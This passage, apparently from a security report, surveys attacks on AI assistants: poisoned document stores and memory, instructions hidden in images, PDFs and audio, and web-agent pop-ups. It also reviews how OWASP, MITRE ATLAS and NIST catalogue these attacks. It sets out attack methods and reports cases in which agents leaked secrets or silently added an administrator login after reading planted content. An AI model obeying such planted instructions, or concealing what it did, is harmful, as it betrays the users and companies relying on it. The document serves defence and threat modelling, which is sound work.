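| Office parking rules | 0.22 | not fetched | not fetched |

The planted note ranks first and pushes the invoice out of the results. Any score above 0.68 would have been enough to include the note. Adding thousands of documents to the store would not raise that threshold unless some of them also closely matched the question.

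### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for such an attack. The planted text must score high enough for the system to fetch it (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question scores very well but doesn't give the attacker's answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to state the false answer as fact.

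In one experiment, researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The simulated attacker could not read the store or query the model. When Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions, it gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Texts that only repeated the question filled all five places among the retrieved passages but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts that only stated the falsehood filled 48% of those places and succeeded 69% of the time. The full attack, which combined the two, succeeded in 88% to 99% of cases across three document collections and eight models, including GPT-4.

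Those models are now old, and the test favoured the attacker. The system fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so 96% of the passages fetched in the Wikipedia test were planted, and little in the model's input contradicted them. In the Halden Freight example, the attacker would have needed five notes that all scored above 0.86.

### One planted document against a newer model

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question. The text gives a false answer and says that sources giving the true answer are outdated. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a version of this attack on four RAG designs, all running OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with 921 questions about facts in Wikipedia. Korn compared it with a false passage that neither imitated the question nor mentioned outdated sources.

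The table gives attack success rates for questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which it retrieved the planted text.

| Design | Plain falsehood | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG: one search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic: the model can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate: a separate model argues for each passage | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive: the model writes code to work through about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

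One planted document misled the ordinary design on about four in five questions, even though the model read it alongside nine other passages. Letting the model search again roughly halved that rate. The recursive design did best, but Korn could not tell whether its method helped or whether it just had more genuine passages alongside the planted one. The debate result is hard to interpret because Korn's version gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

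GPT-5-mini is smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, which may be more resistant. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant than others. But the questions concerned public facts that a model may have learned in training. No model has learned Halden Freight's account number that way, so a company should not expect the same resistance when the assistant answers from private documents.

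### Instructions and falsehoods

A planted document can contain an instruction, such as an order to forward confidential files. This is indirect prompt injection, and the usual defences apply: filters that look for instructions, training that makes the model less likely to follow them, and limits on which tools it can use.

The note about Halden Freight contains only a claim, so a filter has no instruction to find, and the note could look exactly like a genuine notice of new bank details. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. In their own Wikipedia test, planted instructions succeeded 62% of the time and planted falsehoods 97%, partly because the system fetched fewer of the instruction texts.

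Training the model to ignore instructions in documents would not help here, because it would still use the documents to answer questions. Restricting its tools would not help either, because the employee reads the wrong account number and makes the payment without the model sending any e-mail that would need approval.

The company's threat model therefore needs a separate entry for planted falsehoods. It might describe how someone who can add files to the store plants a note with a false account number, and employees who rely on the assistant for payment details then pay the attacker. The entry would also cover honest mistakes, because outdated or incorrect documents can mislead an assistant without any attacker. Korn used the plain false passage partly to represent such documents.

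### Who can write to the store

The access an attacker needs depends on where the documents come from. If the store copies public web pages, anyone who can publish a page or edit a wiki can try to plant text. If it includes support tickets, any customer can try by opening one. Planting a file in a shared folder takes a staff login, which an insider already has, or an employee who saves an attachment there without checking it.

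The attacker in Zou and colleagues' test could not read the store, so a contractor who can upload files but not open any could also be an attacker. The team's reason for trusting the store also no longer holds once a program starts importing tickets or web pages automatically, even if staff permissions stay the same.

### How memory carries an attack into later sessions

An assistant's memory resembles a document store that the assistant writes for itself. The system fetches entries that seem relevant before a session and saves new ones afterwards. An attacker's text has to get into memory only once to affect later sessions, which contradicts the company's assumption that nothing harmful carries over between sessions.

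*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives an example with two phases. First, a user asks an agent questions about an outside source. The source contains a hidden rule unrelated to the questions, and the agent saves it. Later, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event. The agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which exposes the user's personal information.

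Microsoft (2026) found businesses using a similar method for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from e-mail traffic, Microsoft identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Anyone with a website can use free tools to add these buttons, and the attack then needs one click from a visitor. The prompt arrives as the user's own message, so a defence that treats only outside content as untrusted would miss it. Microsoft did not report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory. It noted that results varied between assistants and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred.

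Researchers have tested more hostile versions of memory poisoning. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on AI agents that separate teams published over about ten days in July. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published that month, describes an attacker who sends a single e-mail and never sees how the agent responds. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of it, and behaves differently because of it in a later session.

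The researchers trained a model to write these e-mails by practising on an imitation agent, then tested it on 56 new cases. When the agents checked mail on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked for the mail check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. These figures probably overstate the danger of an arbitrary false memory, because the researchers had inserted 200 candidate memories directly into an agent and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour.

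Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model, so a team that tried only a few obvious phrases would wrongly conclude that its assistant was safe. The failure of simple attacks may explain why Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, struggled to get Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to overwrite their memory files. They made only exploratory attempts, then planted entries in the files directly to study the effects. A user might introduce such entries by copying an agent configuration from a public forum.

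They ran ten trials of each combination. A rule to recommend a particular credit card worked every time with GPT-5.5 and never with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus recognised the rule as a probable attack but usually left it in the file and asked the user whether to delete it. After three successive sessions, the rule was still there in nine of the ten trials, and a weaker model could have followed it later.

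How often a poisoned memory does harm also depends on the memory system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five systems in *MemoryDojo*, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They added an attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, then followed the agent through its later tasks. As with a planted document, the share of later tasks affected is the share in which the system fetched the poison, multiplied by the share of those in which the agent acted on it.

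- For A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, this was 89.8% × 23.4%, or about 21.0%.
- For Graphiti, which returns short facts about how things are related, it was 33.4% × 23.2%, or about 7.8%.

The agent was almost equally likely to act on the attacker's text in both systems once it was fetched, so the difference came from how often each system fetched it. When another AI model refined the text for each system, the shares rose to 44.0% and 9.3%.

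The attack was weaker when memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations, affecting at most 5.3% of later tasks. That maximum was for a system called Memora, where the attack still worked at least once in 45% of test runs. An attack that affects a small share of tasks can therefore still reach many users eventually.

If several people share an assistant's memory, an attacker may need only ordinary chat access to poison it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack that plants records through normal-looking questions. It succeeded more than 70% of the time on three older models, though under idealised conditions.

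### Defences for document stores

Source checks start with a record of who added each document, when, and from where. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers these provenance controls and filters that examine fetched passages before the model reads them. Filters that look for strange text are weak against falsehoods. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity checks did not stop their attack, which used fluent passages written by a language model. A record of origin is more useful because it lets the system give a notice from the finance department more weight than an anonymous upload. If the team discovers an attack, it can also use the record to find everything else the attacker added.

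With access control before retrieval, the system ranks only the passages that the employee is allowed to open. This protects confidential files and limits a planted document's reach to people who can read its folder, but it doesn't help when everyone can read that folder. To prevent poisoning, the team must also consider who can write to each source. If the assistant answered payment questions only from records that only the finance department can edit, the planted note about Halden Freight would never enter the ranking, but the assistant could no longer use correct payment information stored elsewhere.

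Comparing sources helps when several independent documents cover the same fact, as the supplier list, contract and invoice might for Halden Freight. But Korn's agentic design, which could look for more evidence, still gave the attacker's answer to more than 40% of the questions. Following the majority would also cause problems, because suppliers do change banks, and the first genuine notice contradicts every older document. An attacker who can plant several notes could also create a false majority. For payment details, it would be safer for the assistant to show the disagreement and tell the employee to confirm with the supplier. The team would have to build this in, since in Korn's test ordinary RAG gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict at most 7.5% of the time.

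### Defences for memory

It is also hard to filter what an assistant remembers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detector for injected prompts missed 92% of the malicious e-mails, and a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved the false memory in 49% of cases. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a filter may also accept records that become harmful only when the system later fetches them together or something triggers them. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which tested attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found that warnings in the assistant's prompt worked inconsistently across models.

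Asking the agent to report its actions was more effective. When Zhang and colleagues had the user's request also ask the agent to say what it had checked and done, the attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6. The agents still saved the false memory in 67.9% and 33.9% of cases, respectively, so the defence works only if the user reads the report and deletes the entry. That is less likely when the agent checks mail on a schedule.

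Memories can also expire after a set time, and Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and clear them periodically. But an agent that fetches a poisoned memory may write its content into new entries. In Yang and colleagues' refined attack on A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that fetched poisoned content fetched at least one such copy. If each copy gets a new date, the false memory can outlast the original. To prevent this, the system would need to record where each memory came from and give copies the original's expiry date.

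Stricter limits on memory also make an assistant less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and fetching memories freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. The company assistant needs memory mainly for employees' preferences, so its team could block it from saving anything from sessions in which it has read an e-mail, an attachment or a web page. That rule would not cover a link that fills in the employee's prompt, so the assistant should also ask the employee before saving anything from such a prompt.

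## How do instructions in images and audio get past defences written for text?

The company assistant's scanner checks e-mails and attachments for suspicious wording, on the assumption that hostile instructions arrive as text. Many current models can also interpret images and sound, such as a photographed invoice from a supplier or a voice message from a customer, without a program first turning them into text. An attacker can exploit this through multimodal injection, which is prompt injection carried by an image, audio or video.

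### How pixels and sound become model input

A language model does its calculations on vectors rather than letters, and looks up one vector for each token of text. When a multimodal model receives an image, it typically cuts the picture into small square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a vector that represents its content. An adapter, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for text. The model then works on one combined sequence:

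[E(t₁), …, E(tₙ), A(v₁), …, A(vₘ)]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the text tokens, E looks up the vector for a token, v₁ to vₘ are the encoder's vectors for the patches, and A is the adapter. A text filter examines only t₁ to tₙ, so it can't detect a sentence inside the picture, which affects only v₁ to vₘ. As with text injection, the model can't reliably separate instructions from data in this sequence.

Spoken instructions get past text filters in a similar way. According to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026), early voice systems transcribed speech with a separate program and gave the language model the transcript, which a filter could check. Newer models take in the sound itself, because transcription is slow and loses acoustic detail. Some match each short slice of sound to a token from a fixed list, which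 the model treats as extra vocabulary. Others pass vectors from an audio encoder through an adapter, as with images. Neither design needs a transcript, so a threat model that relied on checking one would go out of date when the supplier switched to such a model, even if the product looked the same to its users.

### Readable text in a picture

The simplest attack is a picture of a written instruction. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's internals, only to put the image where the model will process it. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* found that the size, opacity and position of the text affect how well this works. Anyone who opens the picture can also read the instruction, and optical character recognition (OCR) can convert it to text for an ordinary filter to check.

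These checks help only if somebody applies them to images. In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, exploited their absence in Ghostcommit, an attack on AI coding assistants. The researchers first put a plain-text instruction to leak a project's secrets into a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a software project. Two AI code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged it as severe, according to *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, a report by Cyber Security News. The researchers then moved the malicious instructions into a PNG image and added a text file of project conventions, which gave coding agents the seemingly routine task of deriving a constant from the image.

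When a developer later gave the agent an ordinary task, it followed the convention to the image, read the project's sensitive files, and wrote the secrets into the code in disguised form, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). The researchers did not need to make the image hard to read because, as NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes them, "Nobody looks at images."

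The result depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Claude Code, as did every other model the researchers tried there. The tool determines which files are loaded and which conventions are trusted, so a team can't predict a product's behaviour by testing only its model. Malwarebytes doesn't report success rates or responses from the tools' makers.

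An attacker can also leave out words. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, wrote instructions as rows of pictures, like a rebus. Pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe stood for a program that prints "hello world", and other icons stood for commands to read or delete files. Models such as Meta's Llama 4 can interpret them because they are trained to represent images and words with similar meanings in similar ways. OCR finds no text in these pictures, and a keyword filter has no keywords to match.

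### Text too faint for people to see

In July 2026 the AI security company DeepKeep published InkJect, an attack that hides text in images from people, from OCR, or from both. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes two versions. In one, the attacker writes in white or nearly white on a white background, so the image looks empty. In the other, the attacker rotates or distorts the text until OCR returns nothing useful but a multimodal model can still read it, though a person who opened the image might well notice the text. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights for either version, but would need some trial and error to find text that the check misses and the model can still read.

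DeepKeep tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini. All four followed hidden instructions in both versions. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes one test in which a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access, and did not mention it. DeepKeep says these models would have refused the same commands in plain text.

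How often the attack works is unclear. Davison says success rates varied between models but gives no figures. Neither news report includes a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic, although DeepKeep disclosed the attack to both. DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem, and the four models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

Other researchers had already used faint text successfully. In October 2025 the browser company Brave reported that Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, could read instructions in screenshots even when people could not see them. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes Brave's warning that someone signed in to their bank could lose money by asking such a browser to summarise a Reddit post. Schneider's *Multimodal prompt injection* describes a 2025 study by Clusmann and colleagues, who hid instructions in medical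 images and used 594 attack samples to test whether models would give harmful diagnostic answers. Every model they tested was susceptible, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both now long out of date.

Defenders can expose faint text in a flat image because the letters must differ at least slightly from the background for the model to read them. If the background has a brightness of 255 and the letters 252, a program can stretch that narrow range until the letters turn black, then run OCR. Stretching the contrast would not straighten distorted text. For that, a team could have a second multimodal model transcribe each image and then filter the transcript, but the hidden instruction might influence the second model too.

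### Content that appears only after conversion

Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that an attacker can hide an instruction in a high-resolution image so that it becomes visible only after the system shrinks the image.

Suppose a program reduces a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The attacker gives the pixel that the program will keep a brightness of 200 and the other fifteen a brightness of 29. At full size, a person sees the block as roughly its average:

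(200 + 15 × 29) / 16 ≈ 40

The block looks nearly black to a person, but the model receives a light grey pixel with a brightness of 200. A pattern of such blocks can form letters. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation, which are more common, combine several neighbouring pixels instead of keeping one, but attackers can exploit them too with more elaborate patterns.

The attacker needs to know, or work out by testing, how the product shrinks images and to what size. A person who opens the original sees an ordinary picture, perhaps with a slight texture, and OCR on the original may find nothing. The system can catch the hidden text by running OCR on the shrunken copy.

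Other conversions can give people and software different versions of a file. A PDF can store machine-readable text separately from what it displays. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with two PDFs of an algebra quiz. Both displayed the same five problems and an optional challenge, but one also had a sixth problem in its machine-readable text, the equation t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Howard asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex to prepare a worked answer sheet for each PDF. Neither added a problem to the ordinary quiz, but both solved the sixth problem correctly when given the altered one.

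Both assistants ignored other hidden instructions to provide a cryptographic signature and include a phrase from *The Shining*, and both pointed out that problem 6 was missing from the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as "document content, not instructions", but it still solved problem 6. The equation probably got through because it looked like part of the job the user had requested. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

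In the quiz, unlike in InkJect, a text filter could read the sixth problem but a person checking the page could not. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that the same can happen on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where people see a formatted page while most agents receive the raw text, including parts that the formatting hides. An invoice sent to the company assistant could also display one bank account and contain another in its text layer. To catch this, a program could run OCR on the displayed page, compare the result with the extracted text, and flag anything that appears in only one of them.

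### Optimised changes to images and sound

An attacker can also make many small changes to an image or recording, calculated to make the model give a chosen output, so the file need not contain any words, even faint ones. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues introduced this form of indirect injection in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). According to Chen and colleagues, the altered sounds made a model write the attacker's instruction into its own reply, which then became part of the conversation and influenced what the model did next. The attack was a proof of concept on two models, and people could notice the changes.

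Chen and colleagues' own attack, AudioHijack, is much harder to hear. They assumed that the attacker can alter a recording, such as a meeting or an online video, but can't see or change what the user asks about it. Their program starts with a clip of about 15 seconds and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a total score:

L = L_adv + αL_pen + βL_att

The first term is high when the model is unlikely to give the attacker's chosen reply. The second rises as the clip departs from a version of the original with natural echo, so the changes end up sounding like room acoustics. The third is positive when the model gives the clip too little attention, meaning the weight each part of the input has in the model's calculations. This term helps the clip outweigh the user's request. The constants α and β set the balance between the three.

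The researchers prepared each clip using 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, average success rates for the different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%. The attack succeeded least often against SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 distinct audio tokens, which leaves less room for fine adjustments.

Three of the models could use tools. In the most serious test, the clip made them read the user's calendar and e-mail its contents to the attacker. This worked in 95% of trials with Ultravox, 83% with Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% with Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending the e-mail.

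Calculating the changes requires a model's weights, but companies that use commercial services can still be attacked because suppliers often publish close relatives of the models they sell. Chen and colleagues took clips that had worked on such relatives and sent them to commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. The clips triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's agent and 65% on Mistral's smaller one. The rate was 41% on Mistral's larger agent, which has the same audio encoder as the model used to prepare the clips but a different language model. All these clips had already succeeded once, so an untested clip would do worse. The researchers reported the problem to both companies, but their paper doesn't include a response from either.

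The attack also works on longer recordings, though less well. With 15 altered seconds, success on one small model fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. An attacker could plausibly use a meeting recording to attack the company assistant, if the assistant ever summarises such recordings. The researchers supplied the sound as files and did not test phones or smart speakers, so their results don't show whether the attack would work if an attacker played a clip aloud in a room.

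A listener might notice a slight echo in an altered clip and dismiss it. The best check that Chen and colleagues found examines the model's attention for the pattern that the attack creates. It caught 93% of the altered clips, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers weakened the attack's pull on the model's attention to avoid detection, the check caught only 69% of the clips, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. A company that rents its model can't run this check, just as it can't scan the model's weights.

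### Image attacks on web agents

Agents that operate websites often work from screenshots, so anyone who can put an advertisement or a pop-up on a page can put text in front of the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences against pop-ups that look ordinary, such as a request to sign in again. The button leads to a page run by the attacker or starts a malicious download, but its destination is in the page's code, not the screenshot. The pop-up's text can therefore appear harmless even when OCR extracts every word.

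The researchers built harmless copies of ten websites. They counted an attack as successful if, before the defence raised an alarm, the agent requested the file, typed anything into the attacker's sign-in form, or granted a permission. They first used fixed pop-ups, then had a language model that knew how each defence worked rewrite them, with up to ten tries per page. The table gives success rates for agents that run on Qwen3-VL-8B and see only screenshots.

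| Defence | Fixed pop-ups | Rewritten pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B: a model that classifies pages as malicious or safe | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard: checks the screenshot's visual complexity and wording | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction: compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense: gives the agent examples of caution | 36.9% | 69.8% |
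| VPI-Bench prompt: warns the agent about injections | 96.5% | 99.1% |

SnapGuard appears strong against the fixed pop-ups, but nearly all its alarms came from the complexity check, which reacted to how plain the pages were. An attacker who can change the background can evade this check. Several of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in an older test whose pop-ups stated the malicious request openly. A team that relied on that test would have greatly overestimated its protection.

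After Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B on their fixed pop-ups, it stopped all of those attacks, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot agents and 76.7% for agents that also read the page's elements. They did not report results against pop-ups rewritten to evade the new version.

All three models in the benchmark are small and open, with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Leading commercial models have done far better in general tests of browser injection. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a test with repeated attempts, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's claim that no attack succeeded against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But those figures are not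 specific to images, and Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models that followed InkJect's hidden instructions. A low rate in a browser test therefore doesn't establish that a model will resist an instruction in an image it finds in a code repository.

### What gets past each defence

Running OCR on images before they reach the model is worthwhile because it is cheap, lets the company reuse its text filter, and targets readable text, which is the easiest attack to prepare. It misses distorted text, rebuses and optimised changes to the image. Transcribing audio and filtering the transcript should similarly catch spoken instructions, but not AudioHijack, which adds echo rather than words.

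A system can also re-encode a file, for example by compressing, filtering or resizing it, to try to destroy fine changes. Chen and colleagues tried to detect their attack by comparing the model's output before and after four such conversions of the sound. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all four scored below 0.6, probably because the echo survived the conversions. Re-encoding doesn't remove readable text, and in Trail of Bits' attack, resizing reveals the instruction. CyberMaterial's *AI attack hides prompts in images* (2025) recommends resizing methods that don't create the artefacts that attack depends on. Whatever the method, the system should inspect the converted copy and give the model that same copy, because otherwise the model receives something that no filter has checked.

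Showing users exactly what the model receives would expose text that appears after resizing, and displaying the extracted text would have exposed Howard's sixth problem. A preview would not reveal nearly white text unless it also increased the contrast, and nobody would recognise an optimised clip by listening to it. Previews also work only if somebody checks them, and an employee is unlikely to inspect every picture that an agent opens. In the InkJect test, the agent fetched the image itself while working on a website.

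Limits on what the assistant can do don't depend on recognising the attack. Malwarebytes advises restricting coding agents' access to secrets, and an agent that can't read the passwords can't copy them into the code. CyberMaterial recommends explicit confirmation for sensitive actions and warns against approving every tool call automatically. Voxtral-Mini's lower rate in the calendar test suggests confirmation helps, at least if the user reads the request and refuses it.

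Confirmation is weaker when the harmful step resembles the work that the user asked for. A developer who has asked an agent to edit a website expects file changes, so they might approve the one that adds the hidden login. If a picture or recording makes the assistant misstate a supplier's bank details, there is no action for the user to approve, as with the planted note about Halden Freight. The company could avoid some of this risk by turning off inputs that the assistant doesn't need. Its staff may depend on the assistant to read photographed invoices, but if few of them use it for voice messages, the team could disable audio and remove that entry point from the threat model.

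## How well do public lists and threat-modelling methods cover the newer attacks?

Several organisations publish lists of known attacks on AI systems, so the company's team could have learned about poisoned data, poisoned document stores and instructions hidden in images without following research papers. These lists cover most of the newer attacks in some form, though often under headings where a team might not look. Researchers have also adapted threat-modelling methods to software that uses language models, but these methods leave larger gaps.

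The best-known list is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a short ranked list for developers. It has no legal force, but auditors and large customers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests based on the list. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much larger catalogue called ATLAS. It sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the methods used to reach them), and adds sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a third reference, AI 100-2, a taxonomy that defines terms for attacks on machine learning.

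### When each attack entered the lists

For each attack class, the table compares a well-known early example with the class's first appearance in OWASP's list and in ATLAS. Earlier examples may exist.

| Attack class | Early public example | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay | 2023 edition, as its own entry | 2021 |
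| Retrieval poisoning | 2024, PoisonedRAG | 2025 edition, under vector and embedding weaknesses | Early 2025, as RAG Poisoning |
| Memory poisoning | 2023, Greshake and colleagues | 2026 edition, under prompt injection | September 2025, as a form of AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Multimodal injection | 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 2025 edition, under prompt injection | Early 2025, in part, under LLM Prompt Obfuscation |

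OWASP published its 2025 edition in November 2024, so both ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list included retrieval poisoning within about a year of PoisonedRAG. Memory poisoning took much longer. Greshake and colleagues described it in February 2023, but MITRE added it to ATLAS only in September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025). OWASP added it to its LLM list in August 2026.

In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which has an entry for memory poisoning. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, calling tools and carrying memory between sessions. The company assistant fits both descriptions. If its team had checked only the LLM list in spring 2026, it would have found no warning about memory, although OWASP had already published one in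 the agentic list.

Training-data poisoning has been on the lists longest. According to MITRE, the ATLAS tactic that includes poisoning a target model dates from May 2021, and OWASP ranked training-data poisoning third in its 2023 edition. GTKlondike's June 2023 threat model still left it out as too unlikely, so a longer list would not have helped.

The January 2024 and March 2025 editions of NIST's taxonomy both cover poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, and the second added a section on the security of AI agents. NIST treats the poisoning of generative models as a kind of supply-chain attack, whereas OWASP lists poisoning and the supply chain separately. A backdoor that someone plants in a model before the company rents it could go under either OWASP entry. Anyone who claims that a list or method "covers poisoning" therefore needs to specify whose data the attacker poisons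 and at what stage.

### What the headings leave out

OWASP's list always has ten entries, so new attacks often go into old ones. According to Respan, the project considered adding narrow new categories for 2026 but decided that they would fragment the list for no benefit. OWASP put attacks through images and audio into the prompt injection entry, and attacks that subvert fine-tuning into the poisoning entry. If a team copies only the ten headings into a checklist, the checklist won't mention images, audio or memory.

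The text under the prompt injection heading has changed with each edition. The 2023 edition warned that a model could read injections that people might be unable to see, but it described them as text. A team that relied on that description could reasonably have built a text-only scanner like the company assistant's. The 2025 edition referred more broadly to content and discussed instructions hidden in images. *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, a reader's summary of that edition, also lists audio and screenshots, and notes that strong defences for these inputs are still being developed. In the 2026 edition, possible carriers include images, audio tracks, tool outputs, and the model's intermediate reasoning and persistent memory.

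By 2026, OWASP had covered attacks through images for almost two years, and its 2026 edition gives them more prominence. Some trade accounts wrongly present these attacks as new that year.

The planted note about Halden Freight's bank account is harder to place, because it contains no instruction. Three of the 2026 entries could apply:

- Data and Model Poisoning, which now extends to data that a system retrieves when it answers.
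- Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers attacks on similarity search. Respan points out that many of these succeed even when the retrieved content contains no instructions.
- Misinformation, which covers false output that is credible enough to influence a person or another program.

Each entry leads to different defences. A team that files the note under misinformation may ask the model to cite its sources, which would not help if the planted note is the source. A team that files it under vector weaknesses would check who can write to the store and how the system ranks passages, which is closer to the cause.

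ATLAS is clearer about planted falsehoods. Under the definition in MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, the attacker's content may include false or misleading information as well as instructions. The case study that led to the entry, described in Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, closely resembles the Halden Freight example. A user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a vendor's bank details. The attacker's content makes Copilot give the attacker's account number and refer to a legitimate-looking file, and the user sends the money to that account.

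ATLAS also lists the steps of such an attack separately. The attacker finds out which sources the system indexes, writes content that users' questions will retrieve, and gets it into the index. In one variant, False RAG Entry Injection, part of a planted document imitates a separate document, possibly with false details about its origin. If the company marked each passage's source only in the text the model reads, an attacker could use this technique to forge a notice from the finance department. To prevent this, the system would need to record each passage's origin outside that text.

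A more mundane problem is that entry numbers change between editions. Data and Model Poisoning was third in 2023, fourth in 2025 and fifth in 2026, even as its scope grew. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 one, so a threat model that cites a code without a year will mislead later readers. Even the current edition can be hard to identify. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reports that on 12 August, nine days after the new edition's date, OWASP's main page for the list still displayed the 2025 version and described it as the latest.

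### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

Earlier editions ordered their entries by practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the project also used 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the incidents, and 6,639 of them (about 86%) had enough detail to be sorted.

The vote still counts for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they wanted to prevent one noisy year of data from overriding practitioners' collective judgement. If both scores use the same scale, with V for the vote and I for the incidents, the combined score is:

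S = 0.75V + 0.25I

A risk that scores lower than another in the vote can rank above it only if its incident score is higher by more than three times the gap in the vote. Suppose one risk scores 10 in the vote and 1 on incidents, and a second scores 7 and 9. The first still ranks higher, at 7.75 to 7.5, although the second accounts for almost all the recorded damage. These scores are invented, but prompt injection is in roughly the same position as the first risk. It remains at the top of the list, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

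OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). This is plausible, since people usually have no reason to report an injection that a filter blocks or that fails because the assistant has no permission to send e-mail.

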